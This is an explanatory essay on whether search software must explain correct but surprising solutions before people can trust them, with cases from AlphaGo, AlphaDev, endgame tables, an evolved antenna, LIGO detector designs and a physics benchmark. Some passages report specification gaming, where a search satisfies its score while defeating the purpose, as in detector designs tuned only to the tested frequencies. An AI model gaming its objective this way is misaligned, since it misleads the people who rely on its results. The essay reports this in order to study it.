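# Must Software Explain Its Unexpected but Correct Solutions Before People Can Trust Them?

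## What is an unexpected but correct solution, and what is appropriate trust?

In automated search, a computer generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them and keeps the best. Examples include route planners; evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly alter and select designs; reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error towards a reward; and language models whose attempts go to an automatic checker. Occasionally the search returns a correct solution that looks like a mistake to the people who have to use it. Researchers disagree about what those people need before they can sensibly act on it. Some think the software must first explain the solution. Others think that the purpose of automated search is to find surprising solutions, and that a proof, a test or a long record of reliability can justify trust without an explanation.

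In an invented example, a van delivers to three customers on one straight road and does not have to return to the depot. Ana lives 2 km east of the depot, Ben 3 km west and Cora 12 km east. The route planner sends the driver west to Ben, then back past the depot to Ana and on to Cora. This looks like a mistake to the driver, because Ana is the nearest customer and lives in the other direction. But the planner's route is the shortest of the six possible orders, at 3 + 5 + 10 = 18 km. Visiting the nearest remaining customer each time (Ana, Ben, Cora) takes 2 + 5 + 15 = 22 km, and the other four orders take 27, 27, 28 and 32 km.

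With three customers, the driver can check all six orders in which to visit them by hand. Ten customers allow 3,628,800 orders, and twenty allow about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Planning programs can skip most of these, but a person checking their work soon can't keep up. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, note that automated planners carry out searches too complex for people to verify.

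### Unexpected to whom?

The driver's surprise depends on what the driver already believed. A dispatcher who has seen many such rounds might have predicted the westward start. An unexpected solution is therefore one that a competent observer would not have predicted and would be inclined to call a mistake. The observer must be competent because almost anything can surprise a novice.

Research on automated planning has a technical counterpart to this idea. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) calls behaviour "explicable" if it meets the human's expectation of the agent for the task. In the yes-or-no version, a plan is explicable if it is one the human would have expected; a graded version measures its distance from the closest expected plan. *Explicability?* (2018), an overview of the field, represents the agent and the observer with two separate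 planning problems, each with its own model of the world, starting state and goal.

Keeping the two apart helps to locate the source of a surprise. The driver may not know about roadworks that appear in the planner's map, or may assume that the aim is to finish close to home. Or the driver may have the same map and aim as the planner but not have worked through the orders. Supplying the missing fact resolves the first kind of surprise, and stating the goal resolves the second. The third is harder to resolve because the driver lacks the result of a long computation rather than a single piece of information.

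### Meeting the specification and meeting the purpose

The specification is the stated goal or score the software uses to evaluate a solution. Here it is to find the shortest route on a given map that visits all three customers, and the 18 km route meets it. A correct solution must also serve the purpose people had in mind.

Suppose Ana's parcel contains medicine that she needs within ten minutes. At 30 km/h the planner's van reaches her after 16 minutes, whereas a driver who turned east would have arrived in four. The planner's route is still the shortest, but it is now the wrong one. Or suppose the road to Ben crosses a bridge too weak for a loaded van, and the map contains no weight limits. In both cases the driver would have been right to protest, although the reason the driver gave, that the nearest customer should come first, was wrong. Weld and Bansal point out that even when planning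 software provably finds the best plan, that plan may be disastrous, because the proof relies on a description of actions and goals that is usually approximate.

Surprise alone does not show whether a solution is good or bad. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, place welcome novelties on the same spectrum as loophole solutions, which satisfy a specification while defeating its purpose. They write that they have no objective way to distinguish between the two.

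How a solution looks and whether it is right can combine in four ways.

| | The solution is right | The solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **It looks right** | People accept it and benefit | People tend to accept it (overreliance) |
| **It looks wrong** | People tend to reject it (underreliance) | People reject it and avoid the harm |

People may accept a wrong solution because it looks right, or reject a correct one because it looks wrong. Reducing one error can easily increase the other. Telling drivers to follow the planner even when they disagree with it gets them to take the good routes that look odd, but also the bad ones. Telling them to follow their instincts has the opposite effect.

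How a driver should respond to an odd-looking route depends on how often the planner is right, as some invented figures show. Suppose the planner is right on 950 of 1,000 rounds, and the driver finds 10% of the right routes odd and 80% of the wrong ones. Then 95 right routes and 40 wrong ones look odd, so about 70% of the odd-looking routes are right. A driver who refuses every odd route rejects 95 right routes to avoid 40 wrong ones, and still drives the ten wrong routes that looked fine. Now suppose the planner is right only half the time, with the same driver. Of the 450 routes that look odd, only 50, or 11%, are right. The driver is equally good at spotting errors in both cases, but it makes sense to follow odd routes in the first case and refuse them in the second.

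### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account of why the software chose this solution or why the solution works, in terms its audience can follow. When the driver asks "Why west?", several answers would count as explanations.

One answer gives the goal behind the choice, which is that the planner starts west to keep the total distance down. Another explains how the solution works. Ben and Cora live at opposite ends of a 15 km stretch, so any route serving both must reach one end and then cover the whole stretch. Ben's end is nearer, at 3 km, so the shortest route is 3 + 15 = 18 km. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of what philosophy and psychology offer designers of software that explains itself, Miller (2017) takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom "why" can mean "what for?" or "how come?". Ball bearings are round because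 designers wanted them to roll, which answers "what for?". Planets are round through physics alone, so only "how come?" applies. For automated search, "how come?" can mean either how the route saves distance or what steps the program took to find it. A record of those steps may run to millions of lines without helping the driver understand the route.

The driver probably wants something narrower than either. Miller reports that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected, and that they ask "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the "foil", is what they had expected. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) also links such questions to surprise, and adds that the answer need only cover the causes that differ between the two cases. Here the foil is "Ana first", so a short contrastive answer addresses the driver's doubt. Starting with Ana adds 4 km, because it means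 driving 2 km out and the same 2 km back before going on to Ben.

A contrastive explanation also depends on having the right foil, the alternative the person had in mind. If the driver had wondered why the van did not serve the whole eastern side first and leave Ben until last, the 4 km would not have answered the question. That order takes 27 km because the van returns over all 12 km of the eastern road. Weld and Bansal give the example of a program that labels a picture as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. Pointing to the colour helps someone who expected a chickadee, but not someone who wondered why the program did not see denim trousers, which are also blue. People often leave the foil unsaid, so software that offers a contrastive explanation may have to guess it.

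### Explanation and evidence

None of these answers is the same as evidence that the route is the shortest. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel (1965) distinguished two uses of "why". People ask an explanation-seeking question, such as "Why do the planets move in elliptical orbits?", when they already accept a fact and want it explained. They ask an epistemic question when they want grounds for believing a claim, as when someone who has not yet accepted a forecast that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic asks why that should be so.

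The driver's "Why west?" can be a request for an explanation or for evidence. A request for an explanation presupposes that west is right, which the driver doubts. "To keep the distance down" is a fair explanation, but it doesn't support the route, since a faulty planner would have the same aim. If a colleague drove all six orders and read the distances off the odometer, the driver would have excellent evidence but still might not see why starting west saves fuel.

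*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes a related distinction between showing how a program reached an answer and letting a person verify the answer. If a program draws a path through a maze, the user can check it in seconds, although the drawing doesn't show how the program found the path. Computer scientists call such extra output a certificate when it lets a simple independent checker confirm a solution. By contrast, a program that judges the tone of a film review and highlights the words that most influenced its verdict shows some of its process, but the reader still has to read the review to find out whether the verdict is right.

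An explanation can also be a proof. The account of the 15 km stretch explains why the westward start works and also proves that no route can be shorter than 18 km. Hempel held that any adequate answer to an explanation-seeking question must also provide a potential answer to the corresponding epistemic question. But his claim covers only adequate answers, and a driver who cannot tell whether an explanation is true gains little evidence from hearing it. For twenty customers on a real street network, there may be no argument as short as the one about the straight road, in which case an explanation of the route probably won't also prove that it is the shortest.

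### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using what the system provides. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a driver may trust the planner but have no time to switch it on, or may distrust it but follow it on the manager's orders.

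Too much trust and too little trust both do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and leads to misuse, while distrust falls below it and leads to disuse.

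The driver needs more than overall calibration. Lee and See add resolution, meaning how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability. A driver who trusts a planner that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. They also add specificity, meaning how closely trust is tied to particular functions of the system and to particular circumstances. A driver with highly specific trust might follow the planner on main roads, doubt it in the old town, and doubt it everywhere on the day of a street festival. Appropriate trust in an unexpected solution must be quite specific, because it has to match how likely the system is to be right in that particular case.

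Reliance that meets that standard can still turn out badly. Fok and Weld observe that researchers commonly count reliance as appropriate if the person accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. They object that nobody can apply this standard, which they call outcome-graded, until the outcome is known. It can also lead to opposite judgments of indistinguishable decisions. For example, two loan applicants may have identical files and receive the same prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which a person should accept advice when the system can be expected to do better than the person would alone. If someone is right 60% of the time and the system 99.999% of the time, accepting its advice is reasonable even when the advice turns out to be wrong. Counts of overreliance and underreliance across many cases remain useful for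 comparing designs, but they are a poor way to judge a single decision by one driver.

The expectation can draw on more than an overall success rate. Fok and Weld mention photographers who normally leave exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where automatic exposure goes wrong. The photographers' trust is appropriate because they know when the camera fails, and they don't need an explanation of its circuitry to know this.

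### Two sources of trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from following a system's reasoning and finding that it matches one's prior ideas of how to reason about the problem. The paper compares this to trusting a doctor who supports a diagnosis by citing respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from observed performance, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

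For intrinsic trust, the user must understand the system's true reasoning and have some prior idea of what good reasoning on the task looks like. A layperson facing an expert problem may have no such idea, in which case they cannot have intrinsic trust in even a very simple program. Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as "trust in the evaluation scheme". The evidence may come from an expert's opinion, results in actual use or a set of test cases, but the evaluated cases must resemble those in which the user will later depend on the system.

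Unexpected solutions make both kinds of trust harder to justify. The driver thinks a good route goes to the nearest stop first, and the planner's route doesn't. Intrinsic trust is still possible if the driver considers the process in less detail, since few drivers would object to comparing the possible orders of stops and keeping the shortest. For extrinsic trust, a record made up mostly of ordinary rounds, on which the driver and planner agreed, is weaker evidence about the odd ones. A direct check of the single route, such as the odometer test, doesn't fit neatly into either category because it involves neither the planner's reasoning nor its past performance.

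Jacovi and colleagues add two conditions that apply whatever the source of trust. First, trust is always trust in some "contract", a particular thing the system is supposed to do, and people should state which. Trust that the route is the shortest on the map is different from trust that Ana's medicine will arrive in time. Second, trust is warranted only if the system's actual capability causes it, so that a change in the capability could change the trust. A driver who trusts the planner because its screen looks good has unwarranted trust even if the planner is excellent, because the driver would have trusted a bad planner with the same screen just as much. An explanation or an impressive but irrelevant test score could produce unwarranted trust in the same way.

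When software returns a solution that a competent person takes for a mistake, the dispute is whether the software must explain the solution before the person can appropriately trust it, or whether a proof, a test or a record of reliability can be enough.

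## Which correct solutions found by software first looked like mistakes?

The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo had learned from the games of human experts and then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself. During a game it searched ahead through the most promising moves.

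### Move 37 and move 79

In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players learn to avoid this early in a game because it lets the opponent secure territory along the edge. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake.

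After the match, Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at one in 10,000. According to Fan Hui, the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations, so it is a program's prediction of human play rather than a count of past games, and it doesn't measure how good the move was.

AlphaGo won the game, and Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves after move 37, the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. But a player can win despite a bad move, so this is limited evidence that the move was good. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) quotes a professional who blamed the defeat on mistakes Lee made when short of time. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, too many for anyone to check every continuation, so nobody has proved that move 37 was the best move. The evidence for it is the result and expert judgment. In the British Go Association's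 match report, *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, the American professional Michael Redmond says that AlphaGo's moves that day looked dangerous but worked.

AlphaGo gave Go players no usable reason for move 37. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argues that the program must have learned the move's value while playing against itself. A second copy, trained on the same human games, might never have tried such moves and so might have missed it. This explains why AlphaGo rated the move highly, but it doesn't tell a player what the stone does on the board, which the commentators could learn only from the rest of the game.

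Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo's odd moves were bad. Lee's move 78 was brilliant, and Google put the chance of it being played at one in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79. Its value network, the part of the program that estimates the chance of winning, still gave about 70%, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87, according to tweets by Hassabis in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016). AlphaGo played several baffling moves in this game, but by then the commentators had learned to be careful. Techyes' *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) reports that they wondered whether the moves were mistakes or strategies that would eventually work. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

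The physicist Mile Gu, quoted by 9to5Google, explained AlphaGo's moves clearly and plausibly, but they were still bad moves. AlphaGo picks the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. When it is behind, every sensible move scores badly, so it tries moves that would rescue the game only if the opponent misses the one right reply, which a strong opponent finds.

In game four, a spectator who could see AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning would have had reason to distrust its moves after the estimate fell sharply. But the estimate would not have helped at move 79, when AlphaGo had already gone wrong and the estimate was still high. In game five, AlphaGo's move 48 reminded one commentator of the error in game four, while Hassabis thought it might be a creative new idea. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but the win does not show which view was right.

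### A sorting routine with a step missing

Judgments about computer code can be more certain. In 2023 DeepMind applied a similar kind of search to sorting, which means putting a list of values in order. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a program that builds a routine one processor instruction at a time and is rewarded if the routine sorts its test lists correctly and quickly. Programmers had already shortened the routines for very short lists as much as they could. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers took 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and its routine for five took 42, compared with 46. For four numbers, both versions took 28.

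One of the savings comes from what DeepMind calls the swap move. The last part of the standard routine for sorting three numbers receives values A, B and C and puts the smallest first, written min(A, B, C). AlphaDev's version computes only min(A, B). A programmer who read only that line would call it a bug, because C might be the smallest. Mankowitz and Michi (2023) write in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* that the skipped step "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut".

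The shortcut works because an earlier step ensures that B is never larger than C, so min(A, B) equals min(A, B, C). If the values arrive as 5, 2 and 4, the new version puts min(5, 2) = 2 first, max(min(5, 4), 2) = 4 second and max(5, 4) = 5 third. Without the earlier step, they might arrive as 5, 4 and 2, and the same formulas would give 4, 4 and 5, losing the 2.

Justine (2023), an outside programmer, ran DeepMind's published fragment on its own, got a wrongly ordered list and remarked that it looked like a mistake. The fragment relies on two of the three items already being in order, an assumption documented in a comment in the public version of the code.

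The team could tell that the routine worked without this explanation. AlphaDev tested each candidate for sorting three numbers on every possible arrangement, of which there are six, or 13 counting ties. Because the routine only compares and moves values, one that passes these tests will sort any three numbers. Mankowitz and colleagues also proved that no routine with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. The proof had to cover about 10<sup>32</sup> programs and took more than three days, even with methods for skipping many of them. The same approach is infeasible for four or more numbers, so the lengths of 28 and 42 instructions are not guaranteed to be the shortest possible.

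People wanted fast routines, and a routine's length was only a proxy for its speed. For lists of five, the team chose a version with 43 instructions over the one with 42 because it led to more efficient code in C++, the programming language of the library they hoped to improve. In C++, the new routines were up to 70% faster on lists of five and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items. After a review, the maintainers of libc++, a standard C++ library, accepted them as the first change to this part of the library in over a decade.

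Other AlphaDev results were checked less thoroughly. The team tested a routine that decodes whole numbers stored in a compact format on 80 inputs covering common cases. The routine was about three times as fast as the human version on single values, but the 80 inputs may not include a rare one on which it fails.

### Chess endings that nobody can follow

Chess positions with only a few pieces left are few enough for a computer to check them all. An endgame table lists every such position with its result under best play and, usually, the number of moves needed to win. The program that builds the table works backwards. It marks all the checkmates, then all the positions from which a player can force checkmate in one move, then in two, and so on until it finds no more wins. The remaining positions are draws.

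Early tables contradicted some of what experts believed about chess endings. According to chess books, a king and queen beat a king and rook fairly easily, and the defender should keep the rook close to the king. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson had a program defend this ending from a table against the American grandmaster Walter Browne. The program moved the rook away from the king, which seemed likely to lose the rook, and Browne failed to win within the fifty moves that the rules allow. After some study he won a second attempt on the fiftieth move. In 1983 Thompson's tables disproved a belief dating from 1851 that a knight can generally hold out against two bishops. The bishops usually win, but they may need as many as 66 moves.

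Later tables contain much longer wins. In 1991 the computer scientist Lewis Stiller found a position in which a rook and knight beat two knights but need 243 moves to force the decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, who played through such lines, thought a grandmaster understood the moves no better than a beginner.

A table does give one reason for a move, which is that the alternatives draw or take longer. That reason is true and can be checked, but it doesn't help a player find the next move without the table. The grandmaster John Nunn used tables to work out practical advice for some simpler endings, but it seems no one has been able to do the same for the longest wins.

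A table can be free of errors and still be wrong for tournament play. Tournament players may claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A table computed without this rule will list the 243-move win as a win, although a competent opponent would draw.

### An antenna like a bent paper clip

Engineers have to measure how a piece of metal will behave on a satellite because they can't look it up in a table. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, launched in 2006, consisted of three small satellites that needed antennas to communicate with the ground. A contractor designed a conventional antenna with four wires wound into a helix. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center instead used an evolutionary algorithm to design one. Each candidate was a set of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A simulator predicted how the resulting antenna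 would radiate, and the prediction determined the candidate's score.

The antenna the software designed looked like a paper clip bent out of shape. Engineers tend to prefer regular shapes, which are easier to analyse and adjust. Few would have designed this one, though none seems to have publicly called it a mistake.

The team built the antenna and tested it against the conventional design. They reported that a pair of conventional antennas radiated 38% of the power supplied to them, a pair of evolved ones radiated 93%, and one of each radiated 80%. Meanwhile, a change of launch vehicle had altered the satellites' planned orbit, and the first evolved design was unsuitable for the new one. The team changed the target, ran the search again and had a new antenna in about a month.

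The simulator works from the laws of electromagnetism, so in one sense physics explains the whole shape. But that explanation doesn't identify what each bend contributes. The argument for flying the antenna depended on the measurements.

### Gravitational-wave detectors and a simpler quantum experiment

A gravitational-wave detector several kilometres long is too expensive to build just to test a strange design. LIGO, a pair of American observatories, detects gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. At each site, laser light travels up and down two four-kilometre arms, and a passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

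*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a search for better arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters. The search began with a grid of optical parts in which certain settings make a part effectively disappear, so one list of numbers, up to 187 for a three-by-three grid, could describe many different instruments. A program adjusted the numbers to improve the sensitivity that a physics simulator predicted.

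The search used about 1.5 million hours of processor time and produced more than 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's current detectors. The physicists had first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, which made it harder to beat. The largest improvement over Voyager ranged from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 5.3, depending on the kind of signal.

Rana Adhikari, who had led the team that optimized LIGO's detectors in the mid-2000s, could not understand the software's first designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he says that they had no symmetry and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them to him. The researchers then spent months working out what one design did. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre path before the final measurement, and it probably relied on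 a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

To understand the designs, Krenn and colleagues removed every part that made little difference, first automatically and then by hand. Some of what remained was simpler than it looked. LIGO splits one laser beam between its two arms at the corner where they meet, whereas most of the new designs they examined send light into each arm from a separate laser at its far end. These designs respond to a gravitational wave in the same way but can use weaker lasers. One uses two 36-watt lasers, compared with a single 152-watt laser in Voyager.

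The simulations also showed that a search can easily exploit its score. The team scored each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program returned designs that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and useless in between. The team also found that its simplified designs had unacceptable thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors' coatings, because some used very short cavities between mirrors. The team raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimized the designs again.

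So the detector designs are correct only in the sense that they meet the specification in a simulation. On its web page *Generative Optical Design*, the Caltech Experimental Gravity group lists disturbances that the model leaves out, including ground vibration and the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions, and acknowledges that adding them may change which designs are best. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) shows that changing a single setting can alter a design's quality by several orders of magnitude, although the Caltech group expects operators to be able to correct many such deviations by retuning. Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* that discussions about how to design the next generation of detectors were still under way in July 2026.

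A smaller project by Krenn's group, on entanglement, has gone further. Entangled particles share a single quantum state. In the 1990s the physicist Anton Zeilinger and colleagues showed how to start with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D, and entangle A with D although the two had never interacted. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a program called PyTheus to look for the best way to do this. The program's design looked nothing like Zeilinger's, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine, "I was convinced that it must be wrong."

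The program had found a simpler arrangement, using ideas from a different area of optics. Krenn's team confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that the arrangement should work. In December 2024, a group at Nanjing University led by Xiao-Song Ma reported that it had built the experiment, which worked as intended.

### Physics answers that disagreed with the key

Sometimes software looks wrong because an expert has written down a different answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Ramesh Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The evaluators converted the answers into hard-to-guess numbers and gave the problems to five AI agents, language models that can use tools such as a programming environment. Each agent worked through the set once with web search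 and once without.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the problems with web search and 46 without. At first the evaluators thought it had solved fewer, because they had marked several of its answers wrong. When they reviewed these problems with the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

Astra was right from the start, but a grader using the original answer key would have had no reason to think so. A corrected human calculation confirmed its answer. An expert can redo a calculation without following the software's reasoning, although reading that reasoning may well help to find the mistake.

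The evaluation graded only final answers, so it did not show whether Astra reached all of them by sound arguments. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems, notes that numerical agreement does not by itself show that an analytical argument is valid. A physicist who needs only the number can probably accept that uncertainty, but one who wants to build on the derivation has to check it.

Other answers that disagreed with the answer key were plainly wrong. For a four-dimensional problem, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used formulas that hold in five dimensions. Without web access, Astra answered that two solvable problems were impossible.

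### Evidence first, explanation later

In nearly all these cases, a test, measurement, simulation or independent calculation gave people evidence that the solution was right before they could explain it. Move 37 is the main exception, because the play that followed provided both the evidence for the move and the explanation of it.

The explanations also helped people apply the solutions elsewhere. Programmers who know why the swap move works know where else they can use it. Krenn's earlier design program, MELVIN, produced experiments that took his team days or weeks to understand, but Scientific American reports that when they did understand one solution, they could immediately generalize it. In a press release from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a science news service, Krenn says humans now have the task of understanding what the machine has done.

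These cases don't show how often a solution that looks wrong is right, since most of them are famous because the software succeeded. Suppose two programs each return 1,000 odd-looking solutions, of which ten are right for the first program and 900 for the second. If the makers of each program publish ten successes, the two lists will look equally impressive, and readers won't learn the success rates they need to decide whether to follow an odd solution.

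The people who tell these stories also have a stake in them. Much of the standard account of move 37 comes from DeepMind, which compared the sorting shortcut to that move when it announced AlphaDev but did not mention move 79.

Endgame tables and TheoPhysEval are less open to this objection. An endgame table covers every position of its type, and Ramesh Chandra and colleagues report results for all 50 problems and all five agents. When Astra had web search, most of its apparent errors turned out to be errors in the answer key. GLM 5.3 still failed 29 of the 50 problems when graded against the corrected key.

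## Why might a system that looks wrong owe people an explanation?

The argument for requiring an explanation has three premises:

1. People should rely on a system only as far as their evidence supports.
2. An output that looks wrong to a competent person is evidence of an error.
3. Only an explanation can outweigh that evidence.

If all three are true, people should not rely on a solution that looks wrong until they have an explanation for it.

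Hardly anyone disputes that appropriate trust means relying on a system as much as the evidence supports. When a solution looks wrong, that is usually evidence that it is wrong. In the delivery example, the planner was right on 95% of all its rounds, but on only 95 of the 135 that looked odd, or about 70%.

The size of the drop depends on the observer. If right and wrong routes looked odd to a driver equally often, the driver couldn't use oddness to judge whether a route was right. The longest chess wins, which seem to baffle grandmasters as much as beginners, may come close to this. A drop to 70% doesn't always matter, because those odds may be good enough for a parcel round, though not for a dose of medicine.

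The argument depends most on the claim that only an explanation can outweigh the evidence of error, which opponents deny. An explanation can help. Suppose the planner gives a convincing explanation for 90% of the odd-looking routes that are right and 30% of those that are wrong. Then about 86 of the 95 right routes and 12 of the 40 wrong ones come with a convincing explanation, so a route that has one is right about 88% of the time. If the planner explained every route equally convincingly, the chance that an odd-looking route is right would stay at 70%.

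But the odometer test does better than either planner, because a colleague who measures every route will rarely mistake a longer one for the shortest. Opponents also point to proofs and reliability records. Defenders of the premise therefore have to show that such evidence is missing in the cases that matter, or that people need more than assurance that the solution is right.

An explanation works best when people are surprised because they lack a fact. Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), in *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, report a seminar discussion of a navigation system that takes a driver off the freeway, along a slower road and back on at the next junction. The detour seems pointless until the driver learns of an accident on the freeway. The system's log of traffic messages records the accident, but most drivers could not read the log. The explanation also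 serves as evidence here, because the driver can check the accident on the radio.

### Software that explains its own changes

Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues come close to stating the disputed premise in *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems* (2012). They study self-adaptive software, which changes its own configuration as conditions change and may settle on one that nobody foresaw. Such software has to win customers' confidence and help developers resolve surprises during testing and maintenance. Bencomo and colleagues believe both "can only be achieved" if the software can explain itself.

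The main example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean an apartment cheaply without tripping anyone. It can clean at night, when energy is likely to cost less, or when the apartment is empty, which may be during the day. The developers set out these options in a goal model, a diagram that links each way of cleaning to the goals it helps or harms. Night cleaning saves money but might cause a fall, while cleaning an empty apartment is safe but costs more, so the model alone doesn't favour either option.

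The developers break the tie by assuming that there is no tripping hazard, which makes night cleaning the better choice. This is only a guess, so they divide it into two conditions that the robot's sensors can monitor: nobody is in the room, and nothing knocks into the robot. A constant light level suggests that nobody has got up, and a motion sensor detects knocks. If someone turns on a light or kicks the robot, the assumption becomes false, and the robot switches to cleaning when the apartment is empty.

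After a while the owners notice that the robot costs more to run than they expected. A robot that could explain itself would tell them that it has to avoid tripping people, and that it can't clean at night because the occupants keep getting up and turning on the lights. The owners now understand the bill but still find it too high. They ask the developers to make the robot give up on night cleaning only after two interrupted nights in a row. The developers check the robot's history, find that the lights come on more often than they had assumed, and change the software so that after an interruption the robot tries again the next night before switching to cleaning when the apartment is empty.

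The robot had met its specification all along. A certificate could have confirmed this by showing that the rules and sensor readings led to daytime cleaning, but it would not have helped the owners, who needed to know which rule was costing them money so they could ask for a different one.

This is a good reason to want an explanation, but it differs from the one in the premise because the owners were unhappy with a requirement rather than unsure whether the robot had followed it. Bencomo and colleagues also concede that developers could have worked out the same information from ordinary logs, though they reply that this takes time and that users can't do it themselves. That is a practical argument for building explanations into the software, but it doesn't show that nothing else would work.

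Their other example is GridStix, a real network of sensors that predicted floods. Its 14 sensors on the River Ribble in north-west England ran on batteries and solar panels. After laboratory tests, the designers assumed that Bluetooth would leave too many sensors cut off during a flood, so they ruled it out and specified WiFi, which uses more power. In a later simulation based on data from the river, the software monitored this assumption. The assumption proved false, and the software switched to Bluetooth when the river was high or in flood. With 30% cloud cover, the network lasted about 250 hours instead of 180. Above about 40% cloud cover, the monitoring made no difference.

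The software's monitoring record showed why it made the switch. But the evidence that the switch was a good idea was the extra 70 hours, which an operator could have measured without knowing the reason.

Other researchers had already described ways to trust such software without an explanation. McCann, de Lemos and colleagues (2006), in *Can self-managed systems be trusted?*, link trust to predictability. Engineers can predict what a system will do if they can describe it mathematically. If its behaviour is inherently uncertain, they can impose safety margins that keep it close to what they intended. McCann and colleagues also discuss software that learns to detect new faults and shares its detectors with machines in other environments, and conclude that people can trust the shared detectors only if a human expert validates them. The expert might well want to know how a detector works, but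 could also test it on known faults.

Research on self-explaining software has grown since 2012 without settling whether explanations are necessary. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found that 24 met their definition, which requires a system to generate and output explanations of its behaviour while it runs. They rank systems from level 0, with no explanation, to level 5, at which a system can explain its past, future and hypothetical behaviour to every relevant audience. At level 2, a system detects when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. No system that researchers had built went beyond this level. Eleven of the 24 studies, including the one by Bencomo and colleagues, described concepts with at most a partial prototype.

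Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations. Without one, it is hard to compare software that explains itself with software that has only passed good tests, and the claim that confidence "can only be achieved" through explanation remains a belief.

### Machines that operators can follow

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, had made a broader case for explanation. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) starts from the chess table that Ken Thompson also tried out on Walter Browne. At a 1977 conference in Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against a program using the table. They tried many times and failed to win, although every position they faced was winning. As in the games with Browne, the program kept separating its rook from its king. Berliner and Day wanted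 to ask the program about its strategy, but the only answer available was that the move was in the table.

The table's moves were right, but Michie and Johnston worry about a system behaving just as strangely while running a factory, a transport network or a country's air defences. The supervisors responsible for stepping in when it malfunctions would not know whether it was malfunctioning. If an air defence system reports twenty approaching missiles, the officer in charge must be able to ask what the report is based on. Michie and Johnston conclude that people must be able to refute a system's decisions as well as examine them.

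Explanations can also help people refute a system's claim, a use that the three premises leave out. If the officer learns that the warning comes from a single radar, he or she knows to check another one. The explanation is weak evidence about the missiles, since a faulty radar would produce the same explanation, but it leads the officer to much better evidence. A certificate could help the officer in this way only if the system could prove that missiles were on their way, and no computation can prove that from one radar's readings.

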